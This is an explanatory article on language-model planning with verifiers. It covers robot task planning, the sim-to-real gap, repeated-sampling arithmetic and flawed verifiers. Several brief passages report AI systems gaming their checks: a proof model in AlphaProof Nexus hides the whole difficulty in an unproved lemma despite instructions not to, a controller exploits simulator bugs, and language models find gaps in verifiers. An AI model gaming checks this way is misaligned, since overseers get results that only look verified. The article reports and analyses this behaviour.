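Lean computes the result of every proof step exactly, but no program can exactly compute what will happen when a robot reaches into a cupboard. A robot simulator works from estimates of where objects are, how heavy and slippery they are, and how quickly the motors respond. Checking a plan in simulation can rule out movements that would never work, such as reaching through a solid box. But a plan that passes can still fail on a real robot because an estimate was wrong or the simulation left something out.

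### Why a sensible plan may be impossible

Suppose a one-armed robot has to fetch a cup from a shelf, but its arm can't reach the cup without hitting a box in front of it. A language model might propose that the robot grasp the cup, lift it, and put it on the table. VAL would still accept this plan if the PDDL file required only that the robot's hand was empty and the cup was on the shelf.

Task and motion planning deals with both parts of this problem. Task planning chooses the sequence of actions, and motion planning finds movements that carry them out without collisions and within the arm's reach. In the most common design, according to *Text2Motion* (Lin, Agia and colleagues, 2023), a task planner proposes a sequence and a motion planner looks for movements that fit it. If it finds none, the task planner has to propose another sequence. On complex tasks, this back-and-forth can take minutes.

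The robot can move the box first only if it has somewhere to put it. Putting the box on the only free part of the table leaves no room for the cup. Sliding it a little to the left may still leave it in the way of the robot's elbow. An early choice can therefore make a later step impossible, even though each step would work by itself. Geometry can also determine the best order of actions. *AutoTAMP* (Chen, Arkin and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of visiting several places by the shortest route, where a planner can't choose the order without working out the paths between them.

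Traditional systems need people to write the PDDL files and the software that connects the two planners. *LLM3* (2024) argues that capturing the complexity of the real world this way is impractical. A language model can help by supplying general information about everyday objects, for example that a box is usually movable and a shelf is not. But it lacks information about what a particular robot can do in a particular room.

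Between 2022 and 2024, researchers tried several ways to supply that information. Their language models were much weaker than today's, so the success rates are mainly of historical interest, but they help show which failures come from the language model and which from the physical world.

### Estimating whether a step will work

Ahn, Brohan and colleagues (2022), in *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, built SayCan for a wheeled robot with one arm. The robot has a library of skills, such as "pick up the sponge" or "go to the table". At each step, SayCan picks the skill with the highest value of

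P(skill is useful | instruction, steps so far) × P(skill succeeds | current state)

The first probability comes from the language model, which scores how likely the skill's description is as the next line of the plan. The second comes from a neural network that takes the robot's camera image as input. Ahn and colleagues trained this network by trial and error in a simulator, with a reward of 1 when a skill worked and 0 when it failed, so its output approximates the chance of success.

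In the cup example, the language model might give "pick up the cup" a score of 0.6 and "pick up the box" a score of 0.2. If the second network estimates that the robot has a 10% chance of picking up the cup and a 90% chance of picking up the box, the products are 0.06 and 0.18, so the robot picks up the box first. SayCan then adds this step to the plan and scores every skill again, until "done" gets the highest score.

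Ahn and colleagues gave the robot 101 instructions in a mock kitchen, where it had learned its skills, and in a real office kitchen. Human raters judged whether the robot chose the right skills and whether it did what the user wanted.

| Instructions | Mock kitchen: right plan | Mock kitchen: carried out | Office kitchen: right plan | Office kitchen: carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One skill ("Let go of the coke can") | 100% | 100% | 93% | 87% |
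| Explicit wording ("Move the rice chips to the far counter") | 93% | 87% | 93% | 47% |
| Many steps | 73% | 47% | 73% | 47% |
| **All 101** | **84%** | **74%** | **81%** | **60%** |

The success estimates improved planning in the mock kitchen, where the share of correct plans fell from 84% to 67% without them. They helped less with carrying out the plans. On the 15 explicitly worded instructions, the robot planned equally well in both kitchens, but it completed 13 in the mock kitchen and only seven in the office kitchen. The mock kitchen was a physical copy of the office one, so a robot can become much less reliable even when no simulator is involved.

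Small chances of failure also add up over a sequence of steps. With added skills for opening and closing drawers, SayCan chose the right plan for all 21 requests, but the robot carried out only a third of them. A chain of five skills that each work 80% of the time would succeed about as often, since 0.8⁵ is 0.33.

### Checking the whole sequence

SayCan looks only one step ahead, so it might put the box down in a place that blocks the cup. Text2Motion checks the whole plan before the robot moves. A language model first turns the request into facts that should hold at the end, such as the cup being on the table, and proposes several complete sequences of skills. For each one, a planner chooses the details of every skill, such as where to grip an object and where to put it. Learned models predict the state after each skill, and the system estimates the plan's chance of success as

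P(plan succeeds) ≈ Q₁ × Q₂ × … × Q_H

where H is the number of skills and each Q is the estimated chance that a skill works from the state predicted at that point. The planner adjusts the details of all the skills together to make the product as large as possible.

Suppose the robot has a 95% chance of sliding the box a few centimeters, but would then have only a 30% chance of reaching the cup. That plan has about a 29% chance of success overall. Carrying the box to the far end of the shelf works only 85% of the time but raises the chance of reaching the cup to 90%, for an overall chance of about 77%. A system that considered only the next step would slide the box, while Text2Motion would carry it.

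If no complete sequence reaches the goal, Text2Motion builds a plan one skill at a time, using the predicted states to determine what is possible next. It also rejects steps on which several copies of its success estimator disagree. These estimators can greatly overestimate the chance of success in situations absent from their training data, such as putting down a dish that the robot isn't holding.

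Lin and colleagues tested Text2Motion on six tabletop tasks, with ten random layouts each. In one, the robot had to clear two boxes out of the way before it could push a third under a rack with a hook. Text2Motion succeeded 82% of the time, compared with 13% for earlier methods. On tasks like the one with the hook, the methods that looked only one step ahead completed 50% to 80% of the subgoals but at most 20% of the tasks.

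This kind of check is useful, but it often approves plans that fail. On the three tasks where the scene description did not reveal which objects the robot could reach, the step-by-step planner found a plan more than 90% of the time but completed the task only 40% to 60% of the time. At least a third of the plans it approved therefore failed, either because the learned models mispredicted a result or because the language model got the goal wrong.

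In LLM3, the language model chooses the actions and serves as the link to the motion planner. When a movement turns out to be impossible, the model receives the failure as feedback and tries again. It can use a message that the arm would hit the box to work out what to move, much as VAL's error messages helped GPT-4 in ordinary Blocksworld.

### Translating requests into paths

AutoTAMP hands more of the work to a planner, as LLM+P did with PDDL. It translates requests into signal temporal logic, a notation for conditions that must hold at certain times. For example, "get to the kitchen within 30 seconds and stay out of the bathroom" becomes

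F[0,30] enter(kitchen) ∧ G[0,30] not_enter(bathroom)

Here F means "at some time during this interval" and G means "throughout this interval". A planner then finds a path, written as a list of positions and times, that satisfies the formula without exceeding the robot's top speed. Because the planner chooses the order of places and the path together, it can account for deadlines and obstacles that a list of subgoals would leave out.

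A simple program checks the translation for syntax errors. GPT-4 then checks the list of rooms the planned path goes through, with the times, against the user's request. If they don't match, GPT-4 revises the formula.

Chen and colleagues compared AutoTAMP with two other uses of GPT-4. In one, GPT-4 wrote the path's coordinates itself, with up to five rounds of corrections. In the other, it wrote a list of subgoals and a planner found the path to each. The table shows the best version of the second approach where the researchers tried several.

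| Scenario | GPT-4 writes the path | GPT-4 lists subgoals | AutoTAMP |
|---|---|---|---|
| House, no strict deadline | 9.5% | 92.0% | 82.5% |
| House, strict deadline | 9.5% | 49.0% | 82.0% |
| Collecting keys for locked doors | 0% | 0% | 87.7% |
| Several robots gathering ingredients | 5.0% | 17.0% | 100% |
| Several robots making observations | 0% | 0% | 79.0% |
| Several robots passing a bottleneck | 6.0% | 47.0% | 100% |

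Listing subgoals worked better than AutoTAMP when any reasonable route would do, because AutoTAMP could still mistranslate the request, but AutoTAMP did better once deadlines, keys or other robots mattered. In the house with no strict deadline, having GPT-4 check the finished path raised AutoTAMP's success rate from 59.5%, with syntax correction alone, to 82.5%. GPT-4 had often judged its own answers poorly, but here a planner had already worked out what the formula would make the robot do.

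All these scenarios used flat maps with known rooms and obstacles, and a program checked the paths on the same maps. A score of 100% therefore means that every path was correct on the map. The tests didn't cover problems such as slipping wheels or a chair that someone has moved.

### Writing programs for the robot

Instead of a fixed plan, a language model can write a program that reacts to what the robot sees. Liang, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Code as Policies*, gave a model a few examples and a set of functions for detecting objects and moving the robot. For the cup, it might write a program like this:

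```
while not in_gripper("cup"):
    move_gripper_to("cup")
    close_gripper()
```

If the first attempt misses, the program tries again, so it would keep driving the gripper into the box if the movement function doesn't avoid obstacles. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes every instruction is feasible and cannot tell in advance whether a program will work. Before running the code, they checked it only for commands that might be unsafe for the computer.

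Code as Policies measured success on a simulated table with colored blocks and bowls. With familiar kinds of instructions and objects, the language model's programs completed 97.2% of multi-step tasks and 89.3% of tasks that required precise positioning. With new instructions and objects, the rates were 80% and 62%. A neural network trained on 30,000 demonstrations did better at precise positioning when the tasks were familiar (97.3%), but failed almost completely on new ones. The same method also ran on real robots that drew shapes, moved plastic toys and worked in a kitchen. The paper gives no success rates for those runs, so they don't show how much performance dropped outside the simulator.

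Code remains a common way to connect language models to robots. *Code as Agent Harness* (2026) surveys several later systems that monitor the robot and revise the program as it runs. It also describes a system in which language models replace the simulator and predict what a robot program will do. This reduces the need for expensive tests on physical robots, but it runs counter to the component reply, because the check now depends on the language model predictions that skeptics distrust. Another survey, *Beyond NL2Code* (2026), still considers the physical world the main bottleneck for robot code, because programs consist of exact symbols, while a robot's movements are continuous, partly random, and sensitive to calibration and contact.

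### What the simulator gets wrong

The sim-to-real gap is the loss of performance when behavior that works in a simulator is run on a physical machine. In the cup example, it could have any of these causes:

| Source of error | In the simulator | In the kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| Friction | The cup is dry | Condensation has made it slippery |
| Contact | The cup is rigid | It is made of paper and bends when the gripper closes |
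| Sensing | The cup's position is exact | The camera's estimate is off by two centimeters |
| Delay | The arm stops at once | It keeps moving for a tenth of a second, or five centimeters at half a meter per second |
| Missing objects | The shelf holds a cup and a box | There is also a cable behind the box |

A small error can be enough to turn success into failure. If a gripper has two fingers that each press with force F, it can hold a cup of mass m only if

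2μF ≥ mg

where μ measures the friction between the fingers and the cup, and g is 9.8 m/s². For a cup weighing 300 grams, each finger must press with at least 2.9 newtons if μ is 0.5, but with 5.9 newtons if condensation lowers μ to 0.25. A plan that uses 4 newtons will work every time in a simulator that assumes a dry cup, and the robot will drop the wet one.

Running the simulation more often or in finer detail wouldn't reveal this problem, because every run would use the same wrong value of μ. Training a controller in the simulator can make the problem worse, because the controller may learn to exploit a bug in the simulated physics.

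### Measuring the world, or training for many worlds

One remedy is system identification, which means measuring the real system and adjusting the simulator to match. To find μ, an engineer could cover a plate with the gripper's rubber, put the cup on it, and tilt the plate until the cup starts to slide. If it slides at an angle θ, then μ = tan θ, so 14° gives about 0.25. For a whole robot, engineers typically record many movements and tune the simulator's masses, friction values and delays until it reproduces them. This resembles repairing a code world model, except that engineers usually change only the numbers, not the equations.

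System identification works best for properties that stay the same, such as the length of an arm or the weight of a gripper. Measuring a dry cup doesn't help much with the next cup, which may be wet.

The other common remedy is domain randomization. Engineers train a controller in many simulated worlds with different values of μ, rather than looking for the right value, hoping that the real world will resemble one of them. If μ varies between 0.2 and 0.6, a controller that always uses the same grip needs to press with at least 7.4 newtons to hold the cup in every world. That grip would also hold the real cup, wet or dry, but it might crush a paper cup. A wider range protects against more surprises but makes the controller more cautious, and if the range is too wide, there may be no behavior that works in every world. A controller that can sense the cup slipping can do better by starting gently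 and tightening its grip when necessary.

Choosing the ranges takes judgment. *DrEureka* (2024) gives this job to a language model, which also writes the reward function used in training. The paper compares the model's choices with two setups designed by people and tests the results on real robots. It then tries a new task with no published settings, getting a four-legged robot to balance and walk on a yoga ball.

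In this arrangement, the language model sets the training rewards and how much the simulated physics varies, while a separate controller steers the robot and learns to keep it balanced. The language model therefore has to estimate roughly which conditions are plausible, but it doesn't have to predict what the ball will do next.

### What current robots can do

The division of labor has changed since these early systems. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics* (March 2025) reports that Gemini 2.0 could control a robot without any training on robot movements, either by writing code, much as in Code as Policies, or by following a few examples in its prompt.

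Later versions pair two models. Byrne and Xia (2025), in *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*, describe Gemini Robotics-ER (ER stands for "embodied reasoning") as a high-level model that plans tasks, estimates progress, and can call other software to carry out the steps. That software may be a vision-language-action model, a neural network that turns camera images and an instruction into movements. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) presents this pairing as the basis of a general robot agent.

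With this design, the system doesn't have to establish that a whole plan is feasible before the robot moves. The reasoning model can adjust based on what happens, and the action model has learned from experience which movements tend to work. In Zhu's terms, the action model is a policy, since it maps a situation directly to a movement. If it can reliably take a cup from behind a box, it may have learned to predict the results of its movements, but it didn't need a separate simulator.

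Picking things up is still harder for these systems than talking about it. When Google DeepMind released Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, one model could control a humanoid's whole body, but its dexterity still lagged, according to Constantin (2026), in *Google DeepMind’s Gemini Robotics 2 controls whole humanoids*. The newest version, which Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announced on 10 November, improves on this. Google DeepMind tested it on more than 200 real tasks, and its success rates were 30% to 100% higher than those of an earlier model, depending on the type of task. 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026) gives three examples:

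| Task | Earlier model | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Closing the lid of a toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Taking down a hanging cup and putting it on the table | 29% | 75% |
| Sweeping rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |

The robot still failed with the cup a quarter of the time. The sweeping task was even harder, perhaps because loose rubbish moves unpredictably when a brush touches it.

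Results were better on a narrower job in car factories. In a pilot on working Mercedes-Benz production lines in Hungary and Germany, humanoid robots picked metal brackets out of bins and put them into containers in the order the line needed them. 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026) reports a 96% success rate, with the reasoning model tracking the job while the action model moved the arms and hands. Google DeepMind hasn't disclosed how many trials this covers or how long they lasted. If the figure applies to each bracket, a robot would fill a container of ten without a mistake only about two thirds of the time, unless it noticed and corrected its errors.

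These figures come from physical robots, so they are better evidence of what the robots can do than any simulated score, but they don't show how well a simulator would have predicted the failures. To measure the sim-to-real gap, researchers would need to run the same controller on the same tasks in simulation and on the physical robot. If the controller succeeded 95% of the time in simulation and 75% in the kitchen, the gap would be 20 percentage points. Repeating the comparison with a more physically accurate simulator would show how much of the gap came from errors in the simulated physics.

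### Which errors better simulators can remove

Geometric errors are the easiest to remove. If a system knows the shape and position of everything on the shelf, a motion planner can work out whether the arm fits past the box much more reliably than GPT-4 could in the AutoTAMP tests. Better simulators can also reduce errors in friction, contact and delay, as long as someone can measure the relevant quantities and they don't change much afterwards. This is one reason robots do well in factories, where the same brackets arrive in the same bins every day.

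A more accurate physics engine doesn't supply missing facts about the scene, such as whether there is a cable behind the box that no camera or person has detected, whether an opaque cup is full, or whether someone will reach for the same cup. Randomization helps if its designers thought to include cables, full cups and other people's hands, but no such list is ever complete. The qualification problem that affected GPT-4's PDDL files therefore applies to simulators too.

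The robot has to deal with the remaining errors while it acts. Text2Motion executes one skill at a time, then recalculates the details of the remaining skills using the state that actually resulted. A robot can also gather information before committing to an action, such as by lifting a cup slightly to feel how heavy it is or looking behind a box before reaching in.

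## How much must the language model already know?

Suppose a verifier accepted every correct candidate, rejected every wrong one, and took almost no compute to run. Real verifiers sometimes accept wrong candidates, but ignoring those errors shows what the language model itself must contribute. With such a verifier, the model could be wrong nearly every time and still succeed, because it needs only one correct candidate. How often it must be right depends on how many attempts it gets and whether the verifier can check a solution in parts.

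### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

Let p be the chance that a single attempt is correct. If attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

On average, the first success comes after 1/p attempts.

| Chance per attempt (p) | Average attempts needed | Attempts for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 | 5 |
| 10% | 10 | 29 |
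| 1% | 100 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 2,995 |

To succeed reliably, a system must be allowed more attempts than it needs on average. If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is one in a thousand, then 1,000 attempts have only a 63% chance of producing at least one success, and reaching a 95% chance takes about 3,000.

Long plans make p very small. Suppose a plan has 20 steps and the language model gets each one right half the time. A whole plan is correct with probability 0.5²⁰, so the model needs about a million attempts on average. If the verifier can check each step separately, the model needs an average of two attempts per step, or about 40 single-step attempts in all. In general, a plan of n steps that each succeed with probability q takes an average of 1/qⁿ whole-plan attempts or n/q single-step attempts. Checking each step helps much less when the model is reliable. At q = 0.9,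 the same plan takes about 8 whole-plan attempts or 22 single-step attempts.

Naskręcki's *Performance Analysis of Repeated LLM Attempts at a Research-Level Mathematics Problem* describes eleven attempts by a language model at a problem that required seven conceptual steps. Only one attempt produced the right answer, although the eleven together covered most of the solution. If the steps were equally hard, a success rate of 71% per step would give about one correct solution in eleven. At that rate, the model would have needed about ten single-step attempts to solve the problem with a verifier for each step.

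### When the steps depend on each other

Few problems divide this neatly, because a step can be legal and still be a mistake. In the Blocksworld example, stacking A on B too early was legal and the hand could undo it, but in Spanner, walking past a spanner can't be undone. The figure of 40 attempts therefore holds only if the verifier can tell whether the goal can still be reached, which may be as hard as finding the plan.

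The same problem arises with proofs. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov et al., 2026) describes AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system in which Gemini 3.1 Pro writes proofs and Lean checks them. When the system failed, it had often moved the whole difficulty into one unproved lemma that restated the theorem in slightly different form, so dividing the proof into steps hadn't made the theorem any easier to prove. Instructing the model not to do this didn't stop it.

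### How far does repeated sampling go?

Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, measured coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of k samples is correct. The title refers to the idea that a monkey typing at random forever would eventually produce any given text. Similarly, a language model that gives every possible text some probability would eventually solve every problem, but this could take a very long time. For example, a program picking tokens at random from a vocabulary of 100,000 would produce one particular 20-token answer about once in 10¹⁰⁰ attempts.

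Real language models do far better than that. The table shows some results, and the values in its last column are calculated with the formula as if every problem in a set were equally hard. SWE-bench Lite consists of real software issues, CodeContests of competitive programming problems, and MATH of competition mathematics problems.

| Model and task | Samples | Solved with one sample | Coverage | Formula's prediction |
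|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-V2, SWE-bench Lite | 250 | 15.9% | 56% | over 99% |
| Pythia-160M, MATH | 10,000 | 0.27% | 57% | over 99% |
| Gemma-2B, CodeContests | 10,000 | 0.02% | 7.1% | 86% |
| All eight Pythia models, CodeContests | 10,000 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The models are old, but the pattern is still informative. DeepSeek's 56% beat the best single-attempt result at the time, 43%. Repeated sampling could also save money. Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek solved 29.6% of the issues for about $11, while one attempt with GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. The Pythia models, however, solved no problems even with 10,000 attempts. Brown and colleagues suspect they had seen too little code in training.

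Coverage is lower than the formula predicts when problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a model solves each problem in half of a set on 50% of attempts and never solves the rest. Its average success rate is 25%, so the formula predicts 94% coverage after ten samples. Actual coverage is about 50% and can't go higher. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, confirmed that the formula describes individual problems well. Coverage of a whole benchmark rises much more slowly because a few problems have extremely low success rates.

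Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that the formula, applied to the average success rate, gives an upper limit on coverage. As the number of samples grows, coverage approaches 1 − π₀, where π₀ is the share of problems the model never solves. Under a standard model of how difficulty varies, the share of problems unsolved after k samples shrinks roughly in proportion to k^(−α), where α is smaller when more of the problems are very hard. If α is 0.5, halving the unsolved share takes four times as many samples, and cutting it from 40% to 5% takes 64 times as many.

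It is hard to tell whether a model can never solve a problem or can solve it only very rarely. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* describes a test on ten very difficult mathematics problems that GPT-5 had failed to solve in 32 runs. GPT-5 tried each one 100 more times and solved none. A problem with a 1% success rate would have a 27% chance of going unsolved in all 132 runs, but ten such problems would almost never all go unsolved. Epoch AI estimated that even with the runs of every model it had tested combined, the share of FrontierMath problems solved would probably level off below 70%. That ceiling applies to 2025 models, and a better model could raise it.

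### Are the attempts really independent?

Repeated answers to the same prompt are nearly independent. Bay and Yearick compared five sessions in which a small Llama model answered each of 500 problems 256 times, and each problem's success rate hardly changed between sessions. If a model has a mistaken belief about a problem, it has a low chance of solving it on each attempt, and drawing more samples does not correct the belief.

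Attempts become dependent when each builds on the last, as in LLM-Modulo or AlphaEvolve. Feedback can make the next attempt better than a fresh guess, but it can also lead the model to persist in an error, as when GPT-4 kept answering that a disguised Blocksworld problem was impossible. *Mutation Without Variation* (2026) examines whether a language model that repeatedly rewrites a program moves it toward the standard forms common in the model's training data. If so, the search would explore less and less, even with no rule restricting it.

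Coverage is also useful only if something can pick out the correct answer. In the Llama test, at least one of the 256 answers was correct for 88% of the problems, but voting, which picks the most common answer, was correct for only 45% and improved little after about 64 samples. Accuracy also tends to stop improving much after the first few samples when answers are chosen by score. In *Cheap to Draw, Expensive to Trust* (Sarkar and Baichoo, 2026), the median accuracy curve across 185 sets of scored answers was within about three percentage points of its peak by the tenth sample.

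### Can a weaker model make up for it with more attempts?

AlphaEvolve needed far fewer samples than FunSearch, probably in part because it used better language models, but the two systems also differed in other ways.

Georgiev and colleagues made a more direct comparison by running AlphaEvolve with an expensive model and with one that cost about 15 times less per input token and 30 times less per output token. On a fairly easy autocorrelation inequality problem, the cheap model needed about twice as many calls but still cost less overall, beating the best published bound for a few dollars. On harder problems, it tended to need even more calls relative to the expensive model, and on the Nikodym sets problem it never found the most elaborate constructions. But runs that used only expensive models sometimes did worse than runs that occasionally called cheap ones, perhaps because the cheap models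 produced different approaches.

AlphaProof Nexus provides a test with a sound verifier, the proof checker Lean. Its full version, which combined Gemini 3.1 Pro with an evolutionary search and AlphaProof, solved 9 of 353 open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős and his collaborators, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. Tsoukalas and colleagues then tried simpler versions on those nine. A basic loop of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Lean solved all nine, though it cost more on the hardest ones. The same loop with a smaller model, either Gemini 3.0 Flash or Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, solved none. AlphaProof by itself also solved none.

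The comparison somewhat favors Gemini 3.1 Pro because a system built on it had already solved all nine problems. It still shows that, with the same verifier, a loop can go from nine solutions to none when a weaker model writes the candidates.

One of the nine shows what kind of idea the proposer has to supply. It concerns sums of two numbers, one whose base-3 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 3, 4, 9, …) and one whose base-4 digits are all 0 or 1 (0, 1, 4, 5, 16, …). The question, open since 1996, was whether the share of whole numbers up to N that are such sums stays above some fixed positive value as N grows.

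In one attempt, AlphaProof proved the routine parts but not the central claim. Gemini then proposed looking where a power of 3 is close to a power of 4. For example, 3⁵ is 243 and 4⁴ is 256. The largest number below these powers is 121 in the first list and 85 in the second, so no sum falls between 206 and 243. Gemini split the central claim into smaller ones about such gaps, and after some revisions AlphaProof proved them all, so the answer to the question is no. Lean could check this argument but could not produce the idea of looking where the powers are close.

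### What a hint is worth

In a two-dimensional grid of q × q points, a Nikodym set must contain, for every point of the grid, all the other points of some line through it. The aim is to make the set as small as possible. Georgiev and colleagues first gave AlphaEvolve the problem without a hint, for grids where q is a perfect square, and it found sets that left out on the order of q log q points. When they ran the experiment again with the hint that a set could leave out about q^(3/2) points, AlphaEvolve immediately found sets that left out a fixed fraction of that number, and it eventually matched the full figure. For q near 10,000, ignoring constant factors, q log q is about 92,000 and q^(3/2) is about a million.

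The hint gave the size of a better set but not how to build one. It may have steered the language model toward methods it already knew but had not tried. The evaluator scored candidates in both runs, so it could have detected a better set from the start. More generally, Georgiev and colleagues found that AlphaEvolve always did much better when an expert in the problem wrote the prompt.

*Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (Gideoni, Risi and Gal, 2026) reports a similar effect with ShinkaEvolve, an open-source system that resembles AlphaEvolve. The task was to pack 26 circles into a square so that the sum of their radii was as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve reached the best previous result in all three runs when the prompt included expert advice, such as placing larger circles near the center, but in only one of three runs when the prompt was minimal.

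The missing knowledge can also come from a search of the literature. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) added such a search to an evolutionary system. The best score on predicting molecular properties rose from 0.797 to 0.815 (the initial program scored 0.791), and the best score on a circle-packing task rose from 2.735 to 2.981. The language model therefore doesn't have to remember everything, but it still has to recognize which published ideas might help.

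### Comparisons with simpler and random search

Gideoni and colleagues also tested how much evolutionary search contributes by comparing ShinkaEvolve, which uses it, with two baselines. The simpler one gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the same prompt many times and kept the best program. The other showed the model earlier programs that had run successfully, chosen at random rather than by score. With a budget of $20 per problem, the simpler baseline matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four of nine mathematical problems, and the other did so on six.

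Reformulating the problem made a larger difference. On one problem, where lower is better, AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and both baselines had improved the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. ShinkaEvolve and both baselines reached 0.3482 after the researchers rewrote the problem to cover a wider class of functions, an idea that came from people rather than the systems.

The search method can still matter. In tests with a smaller open model, *CodeEvolve* (2025) beat AlphaEvolve when its prompts included other programs as inspiration, but not when it only built on a program's own ancestors.

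All these baselines still used a language model to propose candidates. *EvoMO-SR* (2026) compares a language model's suggestions with random changes in a search for an equation that fits data from an oscillating system. In the standard version, the language model revised each equation while trying to keep its useful terms. In the comparison, a program replaced a random part of the equation with another random expression. Over five runs on each of two datasets, the language model's equations were more accurate, including on data outside the range used to find them. The test is small, but it isolates the language model's contribution better than comparisons between whole systems do.

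### What the proposer needs to know

First, the language model needs knowledge of which actions are relevant. Suppose the robot reaching for a cup behind a box has 22 skills and can apply each to 100 objects, giving it 2,200 possible actions at each step. It then has more than ten billion possible three-step plans, and a motion planner checking 1,000 per second would take about four months to test them all. If the language model can put the right action among its top ten at every step, only 1,000 plans remain, and checking them takes one second. A fourth step would multiply the unguided search by 2,200 but the guided search by only ten.

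The proposer also needs a useful level of description. "Pick up the box" works well as a planning step. Motor commands are too detailed, since a 30-second task at ten commands per second would take 300 steps, and "sort out the shelf" is too vague to check. Mathematicians face similar choices. Georgiev and colleagues asked AlphaEvolve for arrangements of cylinders that all touch one another, and scored each arrangement by the distances between cylinders. This probably worked better than counting the cylinders that touched, because even small improvements changed the score.

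When an attempt fails, the proposer has to suggest likely causes. If the robot drops the cup, a simulator can test whether the cup was wet, heavier than expected, or made of paper, but only after the proposer suggests these possibilities. In the game with the sliding player, the language model likewise had to suggest the squares' color as a possible cause before any test could support it.

Finally, someone or something has to choose the right verifier. A motion planner would find the collision that VAL missed between the arm and the box, but it couldn't check whether the cup was full. In most of the systems described so far, people chose the verifiers in advance. In AlphaProof Nexus, the language model makes part of this choice by deciding when to send unproved statements to AlphaProof.

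This matters for the second step of the skeptic argument, which says that language models do not *reliably* predict the consequences of actions. A proposer that is right once in a thousand attempts can be good enough if it can make many attempts and a sound verifier checks them. But in the cup example, if only one of the ten billion plans works, that proposer is about ten million times better than random guessing. The proposer still has to generate a working plan, because the verifier can only accept plans it is given.

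## What happens when the verifier is flawed?

A proposer that is usually wrong can succeed by making more attempts if the verifier is perfect. But if the verifier is flawed, each extra attempt is also another chance for a wrong candidate to pass. Wrong candidates pass either by accident or because a search procedure, or the language model itself, has found a gap in the verifier.

### How many accepted answers are right?

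Suppose each candidate is correct with probability p. The verifier accepts a correct candidate with probability t and a wrong one with probability f, its false-positive rate. The share of accepted candidates that are correct is then

P(correct | accepted) = tp / (tp + f(1 − p))

The table assumes that the verifier never rejects a correct candidate (t = 1).

| Proposer's success rate (p) | f = 10% | f = 1% | f = 0.1% |
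|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 99% | 99.9% |
| 10% | 53% | 92% | 99% |
| 1% | 9% | 50% | 91% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 9% | 50% |

Suppose a verifier accepts every correct answer and has a false-positive rate of 1%. If the proposer succeeds 1% of the time, 10,000 attempts produce 100 correct answers and 9,900 wrong ones. The verifier accepts the 100 correct answers and 99 wrong ones, so only about half of the accepted answers are right. If the proposer succeeds half the time, the verifier accepts 5,000 correct answers and 50 wrong ones, so 99% are right. A weak proposer therefore needs a more accurate verifier than a strong proposer does for its accepted answers to be equally reliable.

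Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the chance of ending up with a correct answer after N attempts at one problem, when the system picks at random among the accepted candidates:

P(success) = (tp / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᴺ), where s = tp + f(1 − p)

The second factor is the chance that the verifier accepts anything at all, which approaches 1 as N grows. The first is the share of accepted candidates that are correct, and it sets a ceiling that no number of attempts can raise. For a proposer that succeeds 1% of the time, the formula gives:

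| Attempts | Perfect verifier | 1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| 100 | 63% | 44% |
| 1,000 | almost 100% | 50% |

With ten attempts the flaw hardly matters. With a thousand it costs half of the successes.

### Can a weak model catch up by trying more often?

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the ceiling on two sets of short programming tasks, HumanEval and MBPP. Models wrote at least 200 programs for each HumanEval task and 50 for each MBPP task. The verifier was the few unit tests that come with each task, which check a program's output on particular inputs. The researchers then ran the accepted programs on much larger sets of tests to see which were correct.

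One task asked for a function that returns only the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also cut off the decimals, which would turn 2.5 into 2, but it passed because the original tests contained only whole numbers.

The weaker the model, the larger the share of its accepted programs that were wrong. Many models' accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempts, so these models could not have matched GPT-4o however many times they tried.

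A weak model's mistakes can still be easier to catch than a strong model's. In the same HumanEval data, Iyengar found that the tests accepted 1.5% of wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a small model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. A strong model's accepted programs are right more often anyway, because it writes far fewer wrong ones. For example, if a model is right 90% of the time and the false-positive rate is 31%, 97% of its accepted programs are right, compared with 88% for a model that is right 10% of the time with a rate of 1.5%. The false-positive rate therefore depends on both the proposer and the verifier, and has to be measured again whenever the proposer changes.

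Stroebl and colleagues also asked how many attempts a system should make if a wrong answer does harm. They gave 1 point for a correct program, subtracted points for a wrong program that passed the verifier, and gave 0 if no program passed. When the penalty for a wrong program was 4 points, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama and Code Llama models in the comparison, even though making more attempts lost no points in itself. If the penalty is high enough, it is best not to use the model at all.

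The reason is that tasks differ in difficulty. The researchers' own model of the process, fitted to Llama 3.1 8B, treats 58% of tasks as easy, with an 87% success rate, and 42% as hard, with a 13% success rate. The tests accept every correct program and a quarter of the wrong ones. These numbers imply the following:

| Attempt | Chance that the task is hard | Accepted programs that are right |
|---|---|---|
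| First | 42% | 84% |
| Second, after one rejection | 83% | 58% |
| Third, after two rejections | 97% | 42% |

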